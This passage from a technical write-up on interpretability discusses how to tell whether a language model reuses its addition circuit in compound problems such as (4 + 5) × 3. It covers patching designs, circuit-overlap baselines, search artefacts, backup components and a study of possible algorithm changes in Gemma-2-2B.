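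3. **Compare the patched run with real runs.** In later layers, its vectors should be about as close to those from (2 + 6) × c as the vectors from (1 + 7) × c are.

If the patched model outputs 8 × c for several multipliers, the result would be hard to explain by shared reading or writing, or by neurons that track the sum in one task and the final answer in the other. If the patch only copied an answer, the output would be 8 for every multiplier. If the neurons carried only the 2 and the 6, the model would need another adder to combine them, because the patch has already fixed the activations of the usual one. Comparing patched runs with real runs helps detect a route that exists only because of the patch.

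This design needs no learned map. If the sum is spread over too many neurons to patch directly, researchers can patch a linear subspace of the residual stream instead. They should learn the subspace separately for single additions and compound problems, test it on sums that were absent from training, and repeat the search on a model with random weights, where the search should fail.

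## Why apparent separation can be misleading

Researchers can wrongly conclude that a model has separate machinery for 4 + 5 and (4 + 5) × 3, usually because the two circuits they find have little overlap. But a circuit search can give different results even for the same task, so they first need to know how much of the difference comes from the search itself.

### The split-half baseline

The split-half comparison by Rai and colleagues, which gave an IoU of 0.58, can serve as a baseline. Both halves contain the same kind of problem, so any difference between their circuits comes from the sample and the search. Circuits for two different tasks should have an IoU clearly below 0.58 before anyone calls them structurally different.

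The table compares this baseline with the overlaps the team found for different kinds of sums in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the top 5% of connections throughout.

| Circuits compared | IoU |
|---|---|
| Two halves of the same dataset | 0.58 |
| Sums in three different wordings | 0.51–0.56 |
| Sums of two and of three numbers | 0.36 |
| Sums in symbols and in words | 0.35 |
| Random connections | 0.03 |

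Rewording a question from "What is the sum of 20 and 40?" to "How much is 20 plus 40?" changed the circuit little more than drawing new problems would. Switching from symbols to words changed it much more, but the two circuits were still nearly interchangeable. On worded sums, the circuit found on sums in symbols had a faithfulness of 1.00, compared with 0.97 for the circuit found on worded sums. On sums in symbols, the worded-sum circuit scored 0.90, compared with 0.93 for the symbol circuit. Across all five pairs of arithmetic datasets, a circuit found on one dataset scored at most about 0.03 lower on the other than that dataset's own circuit. Circuits with an IoU of 0.35 can therefore transfer almost completely.

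The baseline depends on the number of problems because circuits from smaller samples are noisier. So each half should contain as many problems as each dataset in the comparison between tasks.

### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether differences between circuits reflect differences in computation. They used a task with a fixed rule, in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then unrelated words, then A B C again, and has to continue with D. They varied only how common the words were in the model's training data, using four frequency bands and a fifth, mixed condition. They drew three sets of sequences for each condition and found a circuit for each set in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

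In every model, two circuits from the same band overlapped more than two from different bands. The difference was small but statistically reliable. In the largest model, the IoU was 0.385 within bands and 0.366 across them. Only 27% of the connections in that model's circuits appeared in all five conditions, compared with 74% in the smallest model. From these numbers alone, one might conclude that larger models develop specialised circuits for rare and common words.

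To find out what the apparently specialised connections do, the team ran a further test:

1. Take the connections that appear in all five conditions, and measure how accurately this core performs each condition.
2. Add the connections that appear in only one condition, such as the one with the rarest words.
3. Measure how much accuracy improves on that condition and on the other four.

Transfer efficiency is the average improvement on the other four conditions divided by the improvement on the condition the connections came from. It is 100% if the connections help equally in every condition and 0% if they help only in their own. It ranged from 81% in the smallest model to 97% in the largest, so connections that seemed specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones.

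In the largest model, circuits for rarer words solved 92% of sequences with common words, but circuits for common words solved only 72% of sequences with rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to the circuits for rarer words being larger and containing most of the connections in the others. The 81–97% range does not measure how much accuracy whole circuits kept on other word-frequency bands.

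The core alone kept 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model and only 14% in the largest. But in the four larger models, connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy the core had lost. Much of the mechanism therefore lies in connections that most, but not all, searches find.

The team's search method, ACDC, helps explain this. It automatically tries removing connections one at a time and discards those whose removal hardly changes the output. If two routes carry the same information, ACDC can discard either one, after which the other becomes necessary. Small differences in the input can determine which route survives. The order of the search also matters. In a test on GPT-2 with the gift-giving task, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* changed only the order in which ACDC visited the attention heads within each layer. The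 resulting circuits averaged 353 connections, but only 174 appeared in all of them.

Researchers should therefore find several circuits for 4 + 5 and several for (4 + 5) × 3, then compare the connections that appear in most of the circuits found for each task.

#### Could the tests detect real separation?

Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their tests would detect two mechanisms when two existed. They trained small transformers on a task in which the first token tells the model either to copy a token from the prompt or to answer from a memorised table. In six of these models, ablating attention heads in the upper three layers impaired copying but not recall from the table, while ablating MLP blocks in the same layers did the reverse. The circuits for the two rules had an IoU of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule. Transfer efficiency between the rules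 was about zero.

The evidence for a single copying mechanism is incomplete. Connections found in one band improved accuracy in that band by 0.016 to 0.029 more than in the other bands. The team suspects this advantage is an artefact of the ablation method, because it disappeared when they set activations to zero. But zeroing also reduced the larger models' accuracy almost to chance, which would have hidden a real advantage.

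They also patched vectors between bands, and the model gave the donor's answer at least 94% of the time in the four larger models. But the most effective layer in all four was among the last few, so the patch may have carried an answer the model had already computed. The transfer results are stronger evidence. In a second task, subject–verb agreement, transfer efficiency was 94% to 99%. Neither task needs an intermediate result like the 9 in (4 + 5) × 3.

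### Faithful circuits with little in common

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* deliberately searches for circuits that differ. Its circuits must work with every other connection set to zero, which is a stricter test than replacing activations with corrupted ones. The search trains a switch for each connection to minimise

$$L = L_{\text{fidelity}} + \lambda_s L_{\text{sparsity}} + \lambda_c L_{\text{complete}} + \lambda_o L_{\text{overlap}}$$

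The first term penalises wrong answers, and the second penalises large circuits. The third penalises leaving a working circuit among the remaining connections, and the fourth penalises connections that an earlier search used. The factors $\lambda$ set the weight of each penalty.

On the gift-giving task in GPT-2, the search found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. Both chose the right name every time, but they shared only 96 connections, an IoU of 4.1%. The paper calls this close to chance, although two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. On eight other benchmarks, the IoU between two accurate circuits was 5% to 11%.

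The paper argues that such circuits are all active in normal operation, unlike backups that work only after damage. But when the first circuit is removed, the model chooses the right name only 46% of the time, which is about chance, even though 93% of the second circuit's connections remain. The few shared connections may be essential, or other connections may interfere once the first circuit is gone.

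Across 20 repeats of the search, 7,382 connections appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 appeared in every circuit. The paper concludes that there is no indispensable core. Yet these 11 connections alone were right more than 90% of the time, and three of them alone reached 86.7%. When the search could not use those three, it found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task. It found accurate circuits without them only after the team separated the prompts by the order of the names. IoU gives every connection equal weight, so it can hide a small but important shared part.

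#### The theorem and its assumptions

The paper also proves that a task can have several circuits that share few connections and all reproduce the model's behaviour to within a small error. The argument has three parts:

- **Local linearity.** For the inputs in question, each connection makes its own contribution to the output scores, and a circuit's output is the sum of these contributions.
- **Many possible circuits.** The number of possible sets of connections grows so fast with the size of the model that some very different sets must have nearly the same sum.
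- **A margin.** The right answer is far enough ahead that small differences between these sums do not change the model's choice.

Suppose six connections raise the answer 9's lead over every other answer by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 points. Pairing the connections worth 1 and 6, 2 and 5, and 3 and 4 points gives three pairs that share no connections, yet each pair produces a lead of 7 points. Thirty connections can form about 30 million different sets of ten.

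The theorem shows only that such circuits exist, and the model's own computation may not divide into them. Its first assumption is also doubtful for (4 + 5) × 3, because the connections that deliver the 9 help produce 27 only if others deliver the 3, so their contributions do not simply add up. The assumption is more plausible for the last stage of a single sum, where many neurons each raise the logits of certain answers.

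If two low-overlap circuits can exist for one task, low overlap between the circuits for 4 + 5 and (4 + 5) × 3 may only reflect which connections each search happened to select. Researchers could reverse the overlap penalty and reward the compound search for using connections from the addition circuit. If this produces an equally small and faithful circuit with much more overlap, the original low overlap was not necessary. They should also try to increase overlap with an unrelated circuit, because a flexible search might be able to do that too.

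### Differences in the dataset

A circuit summarises a whole dataset, so changing the mix of problems can change the circuit even if the model handles each problem as before. Rai and colleagues showed this in GPT-2 by mixing gift-giving prompts with repeated sequences in different proportions. When the dataset had no gift-giving prompts, the circuit failed completely on them. When they made up 30% of the dataset, the circuit reached 88% of the faithfulness of one found on gift-giving prompts alone, and at 40% it matched that circuit.

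A mixed dataset can also yield a circuit that leaves out one of the mechanisms. Rai and colleagues ran edge attribution patching (EAP) on an even mixture of sums and questions about which object is in which box, and found a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.71 on the sums but only 0.08 on the box questions. Similarly, suppose a model solves half of its compound problems by chaining and half directly. The search might find mostly the direct method, and the circuit would then share little with the addition circuit even though the model often reuses its adder.

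To avoid this, researchers can group problems by the connections that matter for each one and find a circuit for every group. In the tests by Rai and colleagues, this method cleanly separated different tasks, and it also separated the pairs of datasets in which neither circuit worked on the other's problems. For the remaining pairs, the groups were not consistently more distinct than random ones, so researchers still need to check any difference between groups with a transfer test.

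Circuits can also differ because of the form of the input. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin and others, 2025), a study of vision-language models cited by Rai and colleagues, found that the circuits for different types of input are largely separate but perform relatively similar functions. One could test for this in arithmetic by replacing part of the circuit for sums in digits with the corresponding part of the circuit for sums in words and checking whether the model still gives the right answer.

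### The same operation in another layer or position

A model can use the same mechanism for two inputs but finish later on one of them. In the copying experiment by Bayat Makou and colleagues, the output settled on its final prediction 61–72% of the way through the layers for common words and 78–90% for rare words, although the circuits were largely interchangeable. If the 9 in (4 + 5) × 3 also appears later than the 9 in 4 + 5, comparing the two runs at a fixed layer could miss it, which is another reason to sweep across layers.

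The model may instead use a second adder in later layers, as the depth constraint requires for sequential additions. Low overlap then shows that the components differ, but not that the method does. Researchers can identify a copy by searching all layers for neurons that respond to the same pairs of numbers and have similar effects on the output.

Whether a shift in position affects overlap depends on how researchers define the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues count each connection once for the whole prompt, so a head that works at the closing bracket in one task and at the = sign in another still counts as shared. Quirke and colleagues count nodes that each belong to one position, so their method would count that head as two separate nodes.

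Position can also make a difference. When Rai and colleagues tested recall from a list in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for the third item worked poorly on the eighth, and the circuit for the first item did even worse, with a faithfulness of 0.27. Because their circuits ignore position, the model probably used partly different connections for different places in the list. To measure the effect of position on arithmetic, researchers could compare (4 + 5) × 3 with 3 × (4 + 5), which has the same sum and answer.

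### Backup components

Ablation can make shared circuits look separate if other components take over from the ablated ones. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* recounts earlier work on GPT-2 that found backup heads, which do little in normal runs but copy the right name when researchers remove the heads that usually do so. Other researchers call this kind of compensation the hydra effect. If a backup adder takes over in (4 + 5) × 3 but not in 4 + 5, ablating the usual adder will ruin the answer to 4 + 5 and leave the compound answer intact. The two problems will then seem to use separate adders, even if the undamaged model uses the same one for both.

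The three connections that could perform most of the gift-giving task illustrate redundancy. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. Testing one connection at a time would have made all three look unimportant. The large drop from removing a second connection is puzzling, because the three form a single chain from input to output, and removing one already breaks that chain.

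To look for backups, researchers can measure every component's contribution to the answer before and after ablating the adder. They can then ablate the adder together with the components whose contributions rose. If the model now fails at (4 + 5) × 3 but still solves it when they ablate the adder with random components instead, a backup was probably compensating for the adder. They should also ablate the backup alone, in case the model normally uses it for the compound problem.

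### Problems the model gets wrong

If a model gets most compound problems wrong, the circuit found for those problems may describe how it makes mistakes. For example, a model that ignores the brackets in (4 + 5) × 3 would answer 19. The circuit that produces this answer might have little in common with the one for 4 + 5, but that difference would not show how the model solves the compound problems it gets right.

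Low accuracy also makes faithfulness scores unreliable, because faithfulness divides by the difference between the full model's scores on clean and corrupted inputs. In a version of the box task with two coloured boxes, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right only 57% of the time, and this difference almost vanished. The task's own circuit scored 0.57, while a borrowed one scored 2.49. Rai and colleagues estimated that resampling the test problems could change the score by about 1.22, so they excluded the comparison.

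Researchers should therefore compare circuits on compound problems and matching single operations that the model solves. For the problems it gets wrong, they can find a second circuit by scoring the model's own answers, as de Varda and colleagues did. If the model answers (4 + 5) × 3 incorrectly but its circuit still contains a working adder, the error probably lies elsewhere.

### A possible change of algorithm in Gemma-2-2B

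Some differences between circuits may reflect a real change in method. Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, studied whether Gemma-2-2B adds short and long numbers in the same way. They tested all combinations of one to eight digits, with two worked examples before each problem. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, and it was higher when the longer number came first. This led the team to divide the problems into three groups:

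- symmetric problems, where both numbers have the same length
- boundary problems, where one number has a single digit
- interior problems, which include all the others

For each combination of lengths, they patched attention heads from 1,000 clean runs into corrupted ones and measured how much of the right answer's probability each head restored. They then used correlations and t-SNE, a method that plots similar items close together, to compare the patterns of important heads. The patterns were generally similar within a group and different between groups. In symmetric problems, the most important heads were mostly in layers 14 to 17. In boundary problems, they were in early and late layers. In interior problems, they were spread through the model and included many heads from the other two groups.

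Sun and colleagues conclude that the model switches between algorithms, which may help explain its poor performance on longer numbers. But they define an "algorithmic phase transition" as a sufficiently large difference between circuits, and say they treat changes in structure as changes in algorithm. The copying experiments show that a circuit's structure can change while the algorithm stays the same.

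The team patched only attention heads, assuming that MLPs mainly retrieve facts, but in the best-studied arithmetic circuits, heads deliver the numbers to MLPs, which compute the answer. Gemma splits numbers into digits, so longer numbers occupy more positions, and the heads may route them differently even if the MLPs add them the same way. The patching also apparently included problems that the model gets wrong, which are more common for long numbers. There is no split-half baseline, and t-SNE can create visible clusters even when the underlying groups are not clearly separate.

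The algorithm may still change. The model could retrieve memorised answers to one-digit sums, as Sun and colleagues suggest, but need another method to handle carries in longer sums. The following tests, which include MLPs, would help distinguish a change of algorithm from a difference in routing or an artefact of the search.

| Further test | Expected if the algorithm is the same | Expected if it changes |
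|---|---|---|
| Find two circuits for each combination of lengths, using separate problems | They may differ as much as circuits from different groups | They are much more alike than circuits from different groups |
| Run the circuit for four-digit sums on eight-digit sums, and the reverse | Both retain most of the performance | At least one performs poorly |
| Patch the value of a carry from a short sum into a long one | The next digit changes as predicted | The digit does not change as predicted |
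| Repeat the comparison on solved problems with similar accuracy | Differences between groups may shrink | Clear differences remain |

The transfer and patching tests matter most, because repeated searches can show reliable structural differences even when the computation is the same. Transfer might also fail in one direction simply because long sums need extra connections to read more digits. Researchers could control for this by adding leading zeros to a four-digit sum, as in 00004321 + 00001234, which keeps the calculation simple but gives it the layout of an eight-digit sum. If the circuit for eight-digit sums works on these problems but the ordinary four-digit circuit does not, layout probably explains much of the difference. But a model that chooses its algorithm by length would give the same result, so researchers would also need to check whether the same MLP neurons add each pair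 of digits in the short, padded and long versions.
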